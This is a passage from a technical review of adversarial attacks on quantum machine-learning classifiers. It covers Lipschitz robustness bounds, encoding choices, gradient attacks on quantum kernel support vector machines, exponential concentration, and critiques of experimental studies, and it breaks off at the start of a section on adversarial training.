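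In a test by Li and colleagues, re-uploading did not make gradients harder to estimate either. They compared circuits that encode an MNIST image once with circuits that encode it twice, using 16 to 121 input values $d$. The number of shots per input value needed for an FGSM attack of a given strength grew as $d^{1.96}$ with one upload and $d^{1.99}$ with two, with no significant difference between them. The re-uploading circuits had larger gradients, but their measurement results also varied more, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

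A classifier whose boundary is too simple to follow the true border between two classes mislabels inputs even without an attack, so the simplest boundary is not necessarily the safest. The aim is to use only as much steepness as the task requires.

### A limit on steepness, and a penalty for it

Berberich, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Training robust and generalizable quantum models*, derived a Lipschitz bound for circuits built from gates of the form

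$$U_j(x) = e^{-i(w_j^{\mathsf T}x + \theta_j)H_j} ,$$

where the weights $w_j$ determine how strongly each feature turns the gate and $\theta_j$ is an ordinary trainable angle. If $M$ is the measured observable, the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, with

$$L = 2\|M\|\sum_j \|w_j\|\,\|H_j\| .$$

Here $\|M\|$ and $\|H_j\|$ are the largest absolute eigenvalues.

The proof follows a small change $v$ of the input through the circuit. Gate $j$ changes at the rate $-i(w_j^{\mathsf T}v)H_jU_j$. By the product rule, the final state's rate of change is a sum of one term per gate. The other gates preserve the length of a state vector, so term $j$ has length at most $\|w_j\|\|H_j\|\|v\|$, and the length of the sum is at most the sum of the terms' lengths. The expectation value $\langle\psi|M|\psi\rangle$ contains the state twice, so it changes at most $2\|M\|$ times as fast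 as the state does.

For the one-qubit classifier, $L = 2\times1\times1\times\tfrac12 = 1$, so the safe radius at $x = 1.2$ is 0.362, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.371. With three uploads, $L = 3$. If the output is $\cos 3x$, its value at the same input is $-0.897$ and the safe radius is 0.299. The true distance happens to be 0.371 again.

The bound can also be much too conservative. If half-turns reduce the output of the three-upload circuit to $\cos x$, $L$ remains 3, because the formula depends on the frequencies available to the circuit, not those in its output. The safe radius is then only 0.121, even though the boundary is the same as with one upload. A high $L$ therefore does not show that a classifier is fragile, although a low $L$ does guarantee robustness.

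The angles $\theta_j$ do not appear in the formula. In a circuit with a fixed encoding they are all that training can adjust, so training cannot lower $L$. Berberich and colleagues therefore make the weights trainable too and add a penalty to the average training loss:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_k),y_k\big) + \lambda\sum_j \|w_j\|^2\|H_j\|^2 .$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours small weights and hence a flatter output. The loss term works against it by rewarding outputs far from the boundary.

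The safe radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to $L$. A smaller observable therefore does not help a classifier that uses the sign of the output, although *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning* (2025) lists it as one way to improve the guarantee. Replacing $M$ with $M/2$ halves both $L$ and the margin, and the boundary stays in the same place. Depolarising noise failed as a defence for the same reason.

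### The circle experiment

Berberich and colleagues tested the penalty in simulation on a two-feature task. The circuit had to tell whether a point in a square of side 2 lay inside a circle that covered half the square's area. They used three qubits, three layers of data-dependent gates and 200 training points. For each of 1,000 test points, they drew 200 random perturbations within a budget and counted the point as correct only if the circuit classified all 200 correctly.

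With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound fell to 3.67. This circuit was less accurate on clean data than one trained without the penalty, but more accurate under large perturbations. A penalty of 0.2 gave better results than no penalty at almost every perturbation size. In a separate test of clean accuracy, the best value was 0.15, which also gave a much smoother decision boundary than no penalty. A larger penalty made the output too flat to follow the circle.

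Random perturbations are a reasonable substitute for an attack when the input has two features, because 200 samples cover a small square well. They would almost always miss the worst direction with 784 features, so the experiment shows that the penalty works in a small case, but not how well a penalised circuit would resist PGD on images. Wendlinger and colleagues later applied the same penalty to circuits with 256 inputs, where it also lowered the bound.

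The comparison with a fixed encoding is less convincing. The fixed-encoding circuit did about as well as the one with $\lambda = 0.5$ under small perturbations and worst of all under large ones, which Berberich and colleagues attribute to its high Lipschitz bound and limited flexibility. But they had stretched its inputs from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-\pi, \pi]$. The circuit has 18 data-dependent rotations, so on the original scale the formula gives $L = 18\pi$, or about 57. Without the stretch it would give 18. Training cannot change the steepness of a fixed encoding, but the designer can reduce it by shrinking the range of the inputs, though the circuit then uses less of each sine wave.

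### How far each encoding moves the state

The encodings also differ in how far the quantum state moves when every feature changes slightly. Dowling and colleagues estimated this distance, measured as twice the trace distance, for $N$ features that each change by $\epsilon$. An output between $-1$ and 1 can change by at most this amount.

With angle encoding, rotating one qubit by an extra $\epsilon$ gives a squared overlap of $\cos^2(\epsilon/2) \approx 1 - \epsilon^2/4$ with its original state. The squared overlaps of all $N$ qubits multiply to about $1 - N\epsilon^2/4$, so the largest possible change in output is about $\sqrt N\epsilon$. With amplitude encoding, changing each of $N$ pixels by $\epsilon$ also gives a vector of length $\sqrt N\epsilon$, but the image vector has length about $\sqrt N$ if a typical pixel has size 1. The encoding divides by this length, so $N$ cancels and the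 largest change in output is of order $\epsilon$, with a constant of 2. Dowling and colleagues give this constant as $\sqrt2$ because of an error in their formula for the distance between two states.

For 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the estimate for angle encoding is $28\times0.1 = 2.8$. This exceeds the maximum of 2, so the table uses the exact overlaps.

| Encoding and pixel scale | Trace distance | Largest change in output |
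|---|---|---|
| Angle, pixels from 0 to 1 used as radians | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| Angle, pixels stretched to run from 0 to $\pi$ | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Amplitude, typical pixel of size 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Amplitude, one pixel in ten white (1), the rest black (0) | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The last row shows how much the figure for amplitude encoding depends on the pixel scale. A mostly black image has a short vector, so the same change to every pixel rotates it by a larger angle.

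A theorem by Dowling and colleagues guarantees that the label is safe if the margin exceeds the largest possible change in output. Because a margin can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for angle encoding in radians at budgets above about 0.038. Even at those budgets, a successful attack may not exist. For example, if a shallow circuit's output depends on only ten of the qubits, only ten pixels matter and the largest change is again about 0.32.

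Amplitude encoding allows a larger margin. Two mostly black images that share half of their white pixels are at a trace distance of 0.87, so a classifier could in principle give them outputs of 0.87 and $-0.87$, and a change of 0.63 would not flip the sign of either. A classical program that evaluates the same quadratic function has the same guarantee, because the trace distance here depends only on the angle between the two image vectors.

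Re-uploading lets a perturbation of the input move the state further. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) proves that $r$ uploads multiply the limit on this distance by at most $r$, because each upload adds at most the same amount and the trained gates between uploads preserve the distance already built up. The limit for one upload must hold for every state it might act on, including entangled ones. Rotating all $N$ qubits of a suitably entangled state by $\epsilon$ can change an output by about $N\epsilon$ instead of $\sqrt N\epsilon$. This is why the Lipschitz formula for angle encoding grows with $N$, even though a single upload into unentangled qubits moves the state much less.

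Amplitude encoding needs a much deeper circuit than angle encoding, which takes only one layer of rotations. It stores a 784-pixel image in a 10-qubit state with 783 independent values. If each gate carries one angle and at most ten gates run at a time, preparing this state takes at least 79 layers, not counting the gates that entangle the qubits. In 2024, Wendlinger and colleagues judged amplitude encoding not yet feasible in practice because of this depth.

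## Attacks on quantum kernel classifiers

A quantum kernel classifier uses the quantum computer only to estimate similarities between inputs, so a gradient-based attack needs only the gradient of the similarity score. For the simplest encoding, an attacker can compute this gradient without a quantum computer.

### From the kernel to the attack

The output of a support vector machine is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x, x_i) + b ,$$

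where $y_i = \pm1$ is the label of the training input $x_i$ and $k$ is the quantum kernel. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, between 0 and a cap $C$, so that as many training inputs as possible get an output of at least 1 in the right direction. The inputs with non-zero weights are the support vectors.

A white-box attacker knows the support vectors, their weights and $b$. Only the kernel depends on $x$, so

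$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, \nabla_x k(x, x_i) .$$

If the true label is $y$, the attacker lowers $y f$ by stepping repeatedly against its gradient:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \eta_t\, y\, \nabla f(x^t), \qquad \eta_t = \frac{|f(x^t)|}{\|\nabla f(x^t)\|^2} .$$

Montalbano and Banchi (2024), in *Quantum Adversarial Learning for Kernel Methods*, derive this step size by treating the decision boundary as flat. One step would land exactly on a flat boundary, but the actual boundary curves, so the attacker repeats the step until the label changes. The attacker may switch to a fixed step size near the boundary, where the formula gives very small steps.

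Support vector machines train with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yf)$, which is constant wherever $yf$ exceeds 1. PGD on this loss would not move such inputs, which is a simple case of gradient masking. An attack can avoid this by following the gradient of $f$ itself.

### A kernel that needs no quantum computer

With angle encoding of $N$ features, the kernel is a product:

$$k(x,x') = \prod_{j=1}^{N} \cos^2\!\Big(\frac{x_j - x'_j}{2}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial k}{\partial x_j} = -\tan\!\Big(\frac{x_j - x'_j}{2}\Big)\, k(x,x') .$$

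In an example with two features and $b=0$, the classifier has two support vectors with weight 1, one at $(0,0)$ with label $+1$ and one at $(\pi/2,\pi/2)$ with label $-1$. For the input $(0.6, 0.7)$, the kernel values are 0.805 and 0.643, so the output is 0.162 and the label is $+1$. The gradient of the output at this input is $(-0.588, -0.593)$.

FGSM therefore increases both features. With a budget of 0.15 it reaches $(0.75, 0.85)$, where the output is $-0.018$ and the label has flipped. The adaptive step from the formula above gives $(0.737, 0.838)$, just past the boundary. This step has length 0.194, and the shortest possible perturbation has length 0.191.

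For a larger model with 500 support vectors and 80 features, the gradient has 40,000 such terms, which an ordinary computer still evaluates in well under a second.

Other encodings entangle the qubits, and physicists believe that some of the resulting kernels are hard to compute classically. An attacker with a quantum computer can then compute gradients by applying the parameter-shift rule to the kernel. If each feature enters one rotation gate, computing a gradient takes $2N$ times as many kernel values as computing a label.

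Montalbano and Banchi used ibm_kyoto, a 127-qubit IBM processor, to estimate the 541 kernel values needed to classify one image with 80 features. With 1,024 shots per value, this took about 8 minutes. On this hardware, a full gradient would take 160 times as long, or about 21 hours, and a 50-step attack would take about 44 days. They had computed their attacks on a simulator, which is easier for circuits of this size.

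Even when the kernel is too large to simulate, an attacker can use methods that don't need its gradient. Montalbano and Banchi describe one that uses only values of $f$ to search for an input close to the original whose output is on the wrong side of the boundary. An attacker could also fit a classical surrogate to $f$. Tanner, Kam and Wang (2026), in *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods*, review further methods that efficiently simulate some quantum kernels when the data have a suitable structure.

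### The attack on medical images

Montalbano and Banchi trained their classifiers on 500 greyscale magnetic resonance images of hands and breasts, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, and tested them on another 100. They compared a large encoding, which feeds all 256 pixels into 10 qubits through 260 rotation gates, with a compact one, which takes 80 features that retain more than 94 per cent of the variation in the images. They adjusted trainable angles in both encodings to the task before training the support vector machine. On clean test images, accuracy was 99 per cent with the large encoding and 100 per cent with the compact one.

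For each encoding, they generated 50 adversarial images with a step size of 0.01. Attacks on the compact encoding took fewer than 50 steps per image, while attacks on the large one took up to about 1,270. They then added nine of the adversarial images to the test set. The classifiers mislabelled all nine, and accuracy on the expanded set of 109 images fell to 91 and 92 per cent.

These percentages mostly reflect how many adversarial images the test set contained. Accuracy on the adversarial images alone was necessarily zero, because the attack continues until the label changes. The attack favoured small changes but had no fixed perturbation budget. People could still recognise most of the altered images, but in a few cases the attack had visibly turned an image of a hand into one of a breast. The results therefore show that following the gradient can move an image across the decision boundary,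 but they do not show what share of images an attacker could mislabel within a given budget.

As a defence, Montalbano and Banchi added the other 41 adversarial images to the training set, with their correct labels, and retrained the support vector machine. Both classifiers then labelled all 109 test images correctly. However, the nine adversarial images among them had been computed to attack the old classifiers. The experiment did not test new images computed by an attacker who knew the retrained classifiers. In a similar but smaller test on hardware, the retrained classifier correctly labelled the only adversarial image.

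### Later tests and the Gaussian kernel

Tscharke, Wendlinger and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result for adversarial training in *Quantum Support Vector Regression for Robust Anomaly Detection*. Their model uses a quantum kernel to learn what normal data look like and flags inputs that it reconstructs badly. They reduced eleven datasets, including network traffic, card fraud and MNIST, to five features and attacked the model with 50 steps of PGD. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random anomaly above a random normal input, which is 0.5 for guessing. On some datasets, a perturbation budget of 0.01 cut the AUC by up to a factor of ten. Adversarial training raised the average AUC under attack only from 0.28 to 0.31.

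Tscharke and colleagues also added simulated hardware noise, which did not clearly improve robustness. They computed the attacks only on the noiseless model and transferred them to the noisy ones, which should have made the noise look more protective than it was.

Neither experiment shows whether a quantum kernel is more or less robust than a classical one under an equally strong attack. The natural comparison is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2)$, where $s$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found that classical kernel machines lose accuracy more gradually than neural networks under white-box and black-box attacks. A neural network is therefore a poor baseline, because a quantum kernel classifier's advantage over it might be due to the classifier being a kernel machine rather than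 to the kernel being quantum.

Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, compared a quantum and a classical kernel on detecting cyberattacks in measurements from a test electricity grid, reduced to eight features. One support vector machine used a simulated eight-qubit kernel with entangling gates, and the other used a Gaussian kernel. Both were tuned with the same number of trials. The study scored them by macro-F1, an average over the two classes that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Random guessing gets 0.50.

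An attack transferred from a neural network left the quantum kernel with 89 per cent of its clean score, the highest share of any model. When Islam and Shihavuddin used the quantum kernel's own gradients to attack it, the kernel kept only 2.3 per cent, compared with 24.3 per cent for the Gaussian kernel under the same kind of attack. The last two figures are for the most damaging perturbation budget tested, up to half a standard deviation per feature.

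The quantum kernel scored only 0.56 on clean data, so keeping 89 per cent of that score under the transferred attack left it no better than guessing. The detectors were also too weak to support a general ranking. Islam and Shihavuddin repeated the comparison on data from a gas pipeline and two simulated grids. The quantum kernel again kept a smaller share of its score each time, but the gap was only 3 to 8 percentage points, less than the thresholds they had set in advance. On the simulated grids it scored at least 0.988 on clean data, but white-box attacks still broke it.

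They also ran HopSkipJump, a query-only attack that uses predicted labels to search for a nearby point on the decision boundary. With about 600 queries per input, it missed much closer adversarial examples for many of the quantum kernel's inputs. The median perturbation it found was 3.4 standard deviations for the quantum kernel and below 0.9 for the classical models, which made the quantum kernel look hardest to attack. But random noise of half a standard deviation flipped 45 per cent of the quantum kernel's predictions and 24 per cent of the Gaussian kernel's.

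Islam and Shihavuddin suspect that the search went wrong because of the boundary's shape. Along 26 per cent of random directions, the quantum kernel's label changed more than once within the budget, compared with 17 per cent for the Gaussian kernel. A search that halves the distance between two points with different labels can find a far crossing and miss a nearer one. Another query-only attack, which uses the model's scores, reduced the quantum kernel's macro-F1 to 0.007.

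There is much less evidence on kernels than on variational circuits. Islam and Shihavuddin's overview of earlier work lists only one white-box attack on a quantum kernel. That attack used 600 biomedical images, as did Montalbano and Banchi's. Researchers have attacked variational circuits on a 20-qubit processor, but all three kernel studies computed their white-box attacks in simulation, on small problems.

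### Exponential concentration

Kernels also have a counterpart to the barren plateau, called exponential concentration, in which the kernel values of different pairs of inputs approach the same number exponentially fast as qubits are added. Thanasilp, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential concentration and untrainability in quantum kernel methods*, trace it to four sources: encodings that spread data almost randomly over the state space, entanglement, measurements that involve all qubits at once, and hardware noise. *Quantum advantage without exponential concentration* (2025) describes concentration and barren plateaus as implying each other.

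The product kernel can concentrate without any entanglement. If a feature difference is uniformly random over a full circle, $\cos^2$ of half the difference averages $\tfrac12$. The average over $N$ independent features is then

$$\mathbb{E}[k] = 2^{-N} ,$$

which is 0.001 for 10 features and about one in a billion for 30. Most pairs are even less similar than this, because a few unusually close pairs raise the average.

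This prevents the owner from estimating the kernel accurately. At 30 features, the all-zero outcome used to measure similarity would appear about once in a billion shots. With a realistic number of shots, the estimated similarity between any two different inputs is zero. As Tanner and colleagues explain, the estimated kernel matrix is then almost certainly the identity matrix, in which each training input resembles only itself.

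The resulting classifier fits its training data perfectly and learns nothing else. If $C$ is large enough, a support vector machine trained on the identity matrix gives every new input the output

$$b = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-} ,$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of training inputs in the two classes. With 255 images of one class and 245 of the other, the output is always 0.02 in favour of the larger class. No small perturbation changes this label, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, but both are near one half.

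Exact kernel values would not restore generalisation. *Bandwidth Enables Generalization in Quantum Kernel Models* (2022) analyses a kernel of this type and finds that, without rescaled inputs, generalisation fails unless the training set grows faster than any polynomial in the number of qubits.

A classifier with the product kernel is fragile because the effects of many small changes multiply. Montalbano and Banchi expect concentration to help the attacker, since many inputs then have outputs close to zero. But the gradient shrinks along with the output, as on a barren plateau, so small outputs alone do not bring the decision boundary closer.

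Suppose $b=0$ and each of an input's 30 features lies midway between the corresponding features of two support vectors, exactly $\pi/2$ from each. Both kernel values are then $2^{-30}$. Moving every feature by 0.05 towards one support vector multiplies that vector's kernel value by 4.3 and the other's by 0.21. The ratio changes by a factor of 20, enough to overturn a 15-fold lead. An attacker who computes the product exactly can find this step easily, but one who relies on shots gets only zeros, as the owner does.

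Whether real kernels behave this way depends on the data. Thanasilp and colleagues encoded images of the digits 0 and 1 and found exponential concentration in deep circuits but not in shallow ones. The kernel values in Montalbano and Banchi's experiment were spread between 0 and 1. Islam and Shihavuddin found that the variance of their kernel values fell by only 3 to 6 per cent per added qubit, whereas concentration would have halved it. The successful attacks in the last two studies therefore do not test how concentration affects robustness.

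### Rescaling the inputs

An owner can reduce concentration by multiplying all inputs by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 before encoding them. The encoded states then stay closer together, and the product kernel becomes

$$k_\lambda(x,x') = \prod_{j=1}^N \cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\lambda (x_j-x'_j)}{2}\Big) \approx \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda^2\|x-x'\|^2}{4}\Big)$$

when the rescaled differences are small. For 30 features drawn uniformly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, choosing $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$ raises the average kernel value from one in a billion to 0.20. A few hundred shots per pair are then enough for a rough estimate.

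The approximation on the right is a Gaussian kernel with $s = \sqrt2/\lambda$. If two inputs differ by 1 in each of 30 features, the quantum kernel with this $\lambda$ gives 0.7785 and the Gaussian kernel 0.7788. Two classifiers with such similar kernels have nearly the same adversarial examples, so any real difference in robustness would have to come from a different encoding. *On the similarity of bandwidth-tuned quantum kernels and classical kernels* (2025) reports more generally that tuning $\lambda$ makes quantum kernels resemble classical ones.

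Rescaling also multiplies the kernel's slope by roughly $\lambda$ or less, but this need not make the classifier more robust, because the support vector machine can compensate with larger weights. For example, with one feature, training inputs at 0 (label $+1$) and $\pi$ (label $-1$), equal weights and $b=0$, the output is proportional to $-\sin\big(\lambda(x-\pi/2)\big)$, so the boundary stays at $\pi/2$ for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With more training data the boundary can move, because a smaller $\lambda$ makes each prediction depend on more distant training inputs.

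Islam and Shihavuddin measured the effect of $\lambda$ by adding random noise to 100 test inputs, a weaker test than an attack. At the most accurate setting, noise flipped 42 per cent of the quantum kernel's predictions. Settings at which the model did no better than guessing had flip rates of only 19 to 29 per cent. Another setting, almost exactly as accurate as the best one, had a flip rate of 33 per cent, so changing the setting might improve robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. With 100 inputs, this difference of nine percentage points is at most suggestive.

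A smaller $\lambda$ can also make the kernel easier to simulate classically. *Practical insights into controlling exponential concentration in quantum machine learning* (2026) warns that excessive rescaling can make a quantum model classically tractable. The model's owner would then lose the main reason for using a quantum computer, and an attacker who knows the model could compute exact gradients without one.

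## Direct attacks on variational circuits

An attacker who knows a trained variational circuit can nearly always fool it. The size of the change the attack needs is less clear, partly because each study measures it differently.

### Simulated attacks on images and quantum states

Lu, Duan and Deng gave the first broad demonstration of direct attacks on variational circuits in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*. Most of their simulated circuits classified MNIST digits reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Amplitude encoding stored the 256 pixels in eight qubits, and one or two more qubits supplied the label. Another task was to classify simulated images of cold atoms by whether the atoms were in a topological phase, which is defined by a global property of the system. The attacks were FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small gradient steps much as PGD does.

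In the table, fidelity is the average squared overlap between the clean and attacked states, so 1 means no change.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Attack | Fidelity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 9 | 98% | BIM, 3 steps of 0.1 | 0.923 | 15.6% |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 98% | FGSM, 0.03 | 0.901 | 0% |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | 91.6% | BIM, 3 steps of 0.1 | 0.943 | 23.7% |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | 91.6% | FGSM, 0.05 | 0.528 | 0% |
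| Topological phases | about 90% | BIM, 3 steps of 0.01 | 0.988 | 31.6% |
| Topological phases | about 90% | FGSM, 0.03 | 0.952 | 6.3% |

Guessing between two classes would give 50 per cent accuracy, so these attacks push the classifier towards the wrong label rather than just scrambling the input. Random noise had a much milder effect. When Lu and colleagues applied depolarising noise to every qubit, accuracy fell only in rough proportion to the loss of fidelity.

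The budgets are larger than they look. FGSM changed each of the 256 amplitudes, whose squares add up to 1, so a typical amplitude is only 0.0625 and a step of 0.03 is almost half of that. In an image with one white pixel in five and the rest black, each white pixel has an amplitude of 0.14, so the step is about a fifth of the range from black to white. The zero for four digits is weak evidence about small changes, because a fidelity of 0.528 means an angle of 43 degrees between the clean and attacked image vectors.

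In every task, the one-step attack (FGSM) reduced accuracy more than the iterative one (BIM), but it also moved the states further. Athalye and colleagues list stronger one-step attacks as a sign of gradient masking, but the larger shift is a simpler explanation here. With five steps instead of three, BIM reduced accuracy on the digits 1 and 9 to zero while the average fidelity was still above 0.73.

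An attacker can also choose which wrong label the classifier assigns. Lu and colleagues used three steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), each of size 0.05, to push images towards one target digit at a time. Accuracy on images of the other three digits fell to between 0 and 6.6 per cent, depending on the target.

Circuits that classify quantum data were no safer from attack. One circuit sorted ground states of an eight-spin Ising chain by magnetic phase, with about 98 per cent accuracy on clean inputs. After ten BIM steps of size 0.05, it mislabelled every state, including those far from the phase transition. These inputs are already quantum states, so a poor choice of encoding cannot be the cause.

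Such an attacker can change every amplitude independently, which would be hard to do in a laboratory. Lu and colleagues therefore also attacked the digit circuit using only single-qubit rotations. After six BIM steps, the circuit still labelled about 14 per cent of the images correctly, although the fidelity had fallen to 0.2. Local rotations can fool the circuit, but they have to disturb the state far more than the unrestricted attack does.

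### Attacks on a superconducting processor

An attack computed on an ideal model might work less well on hardware because of the processor's noise. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, tested this on a row of ten qubits whose two-qubit gates had an average fidelity of 99.4 per cent. Their main task was to distinguish magnetic resonance images of hands from those of breasts, again at 16 by 16 pixels.

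The circuit had 26 layers of rotations on ten qubits, with entangling gates between groups of layers. Each of the 260 rotations combined a trainable angle with a pixel value, or with zero in the four rotations left without a pixel. The circuit did not use amplitude encoding because the processor could not prepare such highly entangled states well enough. After training on 500 images, it labelled 97 per cent of 100 test images correctly.

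Ren and colleagues then computed an adversarial version of every test image on a classical computer and ran these images on the processor, which mislabelled all of them. They describe the changes as almost imperceptible but give no numerical limit on their size in the main text. A second circuit, which classified the digits 0 and 1 with 99 per cent accuracy, was also vulnerable.

This circuit has an unusual property that bears on the argument from vanishing gradients. The angle of gate $j$ is $2x_j + \theta_j$, where $x_j$ is the pixel and $\theta_j$ the trainable angle, so for any one image

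$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = 2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j} .$$

In the circuit that Ren and colleagues trained, the attacker's gradient is the same as the trainer's apart from a factor of two, though the two need not be related in other circuits. They measured the training gradients on the processor, and an attacker with access to the same processor could use the same measurements to build an attack. On a barren plateau, the gradients would be too small to use for either training or the attack.

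The second part of the experiment used quantum data. The ten qubits started in an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s and then interacted for about 400 nanoseconds. The pattern disappears in the thermal phase and persists in the localised phase. A circuit with 150 trainable angles learned to tell the two phases apart with near-perfect accuracy. The attacker applied three small rotations to each qubit before the interaction, choosing them using gradients measured on the device. In a sample of ten states from each phase, the circuit then mislabelled all the localised states and half the thermal ones.

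Ren and colleagues limited each rotation to 0.5 radians, but two of the three rotations are about the same axis and can combine into a rotation of one radian. A rotation of that size can reduce the squared overlap between the clean and attacked states to 0.77 for a single qubit and 0.07 for all ten. Ren and colleagues instead judged similarity by checking that each attacked state still showed the magnetisation pattern typical of its phase. By this standard the correct labels should not have changed, but the attacked states may have been far from the originals by the distance measures used in robustness proofs.

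### Angle and amplitude encoding on digits and malware

Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared the two encodings more directly, using simulated nine-qubit circuits. The datasets were MNIST, with all ten digits, and Android malware from 23 families. For the circuits, they reduced the data by principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums. Circuits with angle encoding received nine components, uploaded again in every layer, while those with amplitude encoding received 512 components, uploaded once. A small classical layer turned the nine measured expectation values into a label. For comparison, a classical network received the full data.

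Nowmi and colleagues report the share of clean accuracy that each model kept under attack. Multiplying this share by the clean accuracy gives the following accuracies under PGD:

| Model | MNIST, clean | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.10$ | Malware, clean | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, 2 layers | 66% | 32% | 3% | 50% | 19% | 15% |
| Angle, 50 layers | 77% | 25% | 2% | 32% | 4% | 1% |
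| Amplitude, 2 layers | 51% | 14% | 2% | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| Amplitude, 50 layers | 93% | 22% | 0% | 67% | 15% | 0% |
| Classical network | 97% | 95% | 9% | 96% | 93% | 10% |

The abstract describes shallow circuits with angle encoding as "substantially more stable" than those with amplitude encoding. The table supports this for malware, and for digits at the smallest budget. For digits at a budget of 0.10, the two accuracies are 3 and 2 per cent, both worse than guessing. For malware at 50 layers and the smallest budget, the ranking reverses, with amplitude encoding keeping 15 per cent accuracy and angle encoding 4 per cent.

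With angle encoding, the deeper circuit was less robust. Nowmi and colleagues attribute this to the 50-layer circuit's poor clean accuracy. That fits the malware results but not MNIST, where the deeper circuit was more accurate on clean images and still less robust. Re-uploading explains both datasets better, because uploading the data 50 times allows a much steeper output than uploading it twice. With amplitude encoding, which uploads the data once, the share of accuracy that survived a budget of 0.01 on MNIST changed little with depth, from 27 to 24 per cent.

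On malware, the shallow circuit with angle encoding beat the classical network by 15 per cent to 10 at a budget of 0.10, and by 13 per cent to 2 at 0.15. Nowmi and colleagues suggest that encoding each feature on its own qubit limits how far a perturbation to one feature spreads to the others. The number of inputs may matter as much. The circuit has only nine, so an attacker who can change every feature by $\epsilon$ has far fewer to change than in the classical network.

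A second apparent advantage disappeared under a stronger attack. On malware, FGSM left the 50-layer angle circuit with 16 per cent of its clean accuracy at a budget of 0.01 and 15 per cent at 0.15, so the larger budget seemed to make little difference. The classical network kept slightly less, 13 per cent, at 0.15. PGD, the stronger attack, reduced both models to 2 per cent. A decision boundary with many folds would have this effect, because FGSM can overshoot them.

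The headline claim that amplitude encoding also collapses under noise comes from a separate test without attacks. With depolarising noise of strength 0.01 on the gates, the two-layer angle-encoded circuit kept a clean accuracy of 59 per cent on MNIST, while the amplitude-encoded one fell to 10 per cent, which is chance level. A likely cause is noise from the long circuit that prepares an amplitude-encoded state. Nowmi and colleagues did not run FGSM or PGD on noisy circuits because the simulations would have needed too much computation.

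### A two-qubit circuit and a different quantum design

In a much smaller test for their roadmap, Catak and colleagues trained a two-qubit circuit with angle encoding and four trainable angles on "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The circuit reached 87.5 per cent accuracy on 600 clean test points. According to their abstract, such classifiers are not equally vulnerable to changes in the classical input and in the quantum state.

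Some asymmetry is expected because the two budgets are in different units. Shifting both input angles by 0.1 moves the encoded state by a trace distance of only 0.07. An attacker who can change the state directly by a trace distance of 0.1 can move it further, and in directions that no change to the input can produce.

Catak and colleagues also found that measurement outcomes were much more evenly split for wrong predictions on clean data than for correct ones, with an average entropy of 0.90 bits against 0.47. They propose refusing to classify an input if the entropy exceeds 0.7 bits, which for a single measured qubit means an output between about $-0.62$ and $0.62$. An adversarial example just past the decision boundary would then get no label. To get a confident wrong label from the one-qubit classifier at $x = 1.2$, an attacker would have to move the input by 1.04 instead of 0.371. But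 the classifier would also refuse the clean input, whose output is 0.362, and an attacker could push other valid inputs into the range it refuses.

The most favourable result comes from a design without trainable quantum gates. In *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning*, Tariq, Talha and colleagues (2025) simulated an array of four to ten Rydberg atoms, atoms in highly excited states that interact strongly with one another. Their method shrinks an image, cuts it into patches and reduces each patch to one number per atom, which sets how far the driving laser is detuned at that atom. The atoms then interact for three microseconds, and the simulation records average measurements of single atoms and pairs at six moments. For ten atoms, this gives 330 numbers per patch, which the method averages over the patches and passes to a small classical network.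 Training adjusts only that network, and the fixed quantum part is called a reservoir.

Tariq and colleagues attacked the model with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. They used MNIST and two similar datasets, with 100 images per class, 30 per cent of them held out for testing. They claim in their abstract that the model was significantly more accurate than purely classical models "across all perturbation strengths tested", up to a budget of 0.1.

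The reservoir also improved accuracy on clean images, so its higher accuracy under attack does not show that it lost less accuracy to the attack. The summary score averages its lead over all budgets, so a model that started higher than the classical network but lost just as many points would get a positive score. Small leads could also be chance, because with about 300 test images, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

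The attacks were also fairly weak. PGD took 100 steps of 0.001, so it could only just reach the largest budget, and only if the gradient never changed sign. For DeepFool, the limit of 0.1 applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, whereas changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 gives a perturbation 28 times as long. In the main comparison, the number of classes rose with the number of atoms, so it is hard to tell what a larger reservoir contributes.

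A useful control would be the same classical network with the same shrinking, cutting and averaging of the image, but without the atoms. These steps discard part of any perturbation before the quantum system is involved, and could account for some of the gain. Query-only attacks would be another check. Until someone runs such tests, the result is a reason to study reservoirs further, but weak evidence that quantum dynamics protect a classifier.

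### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main defence that researchers have tried on circuits. Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean inputs, while adversarial training lowers it on the worst inputs that an attacker could make from them:

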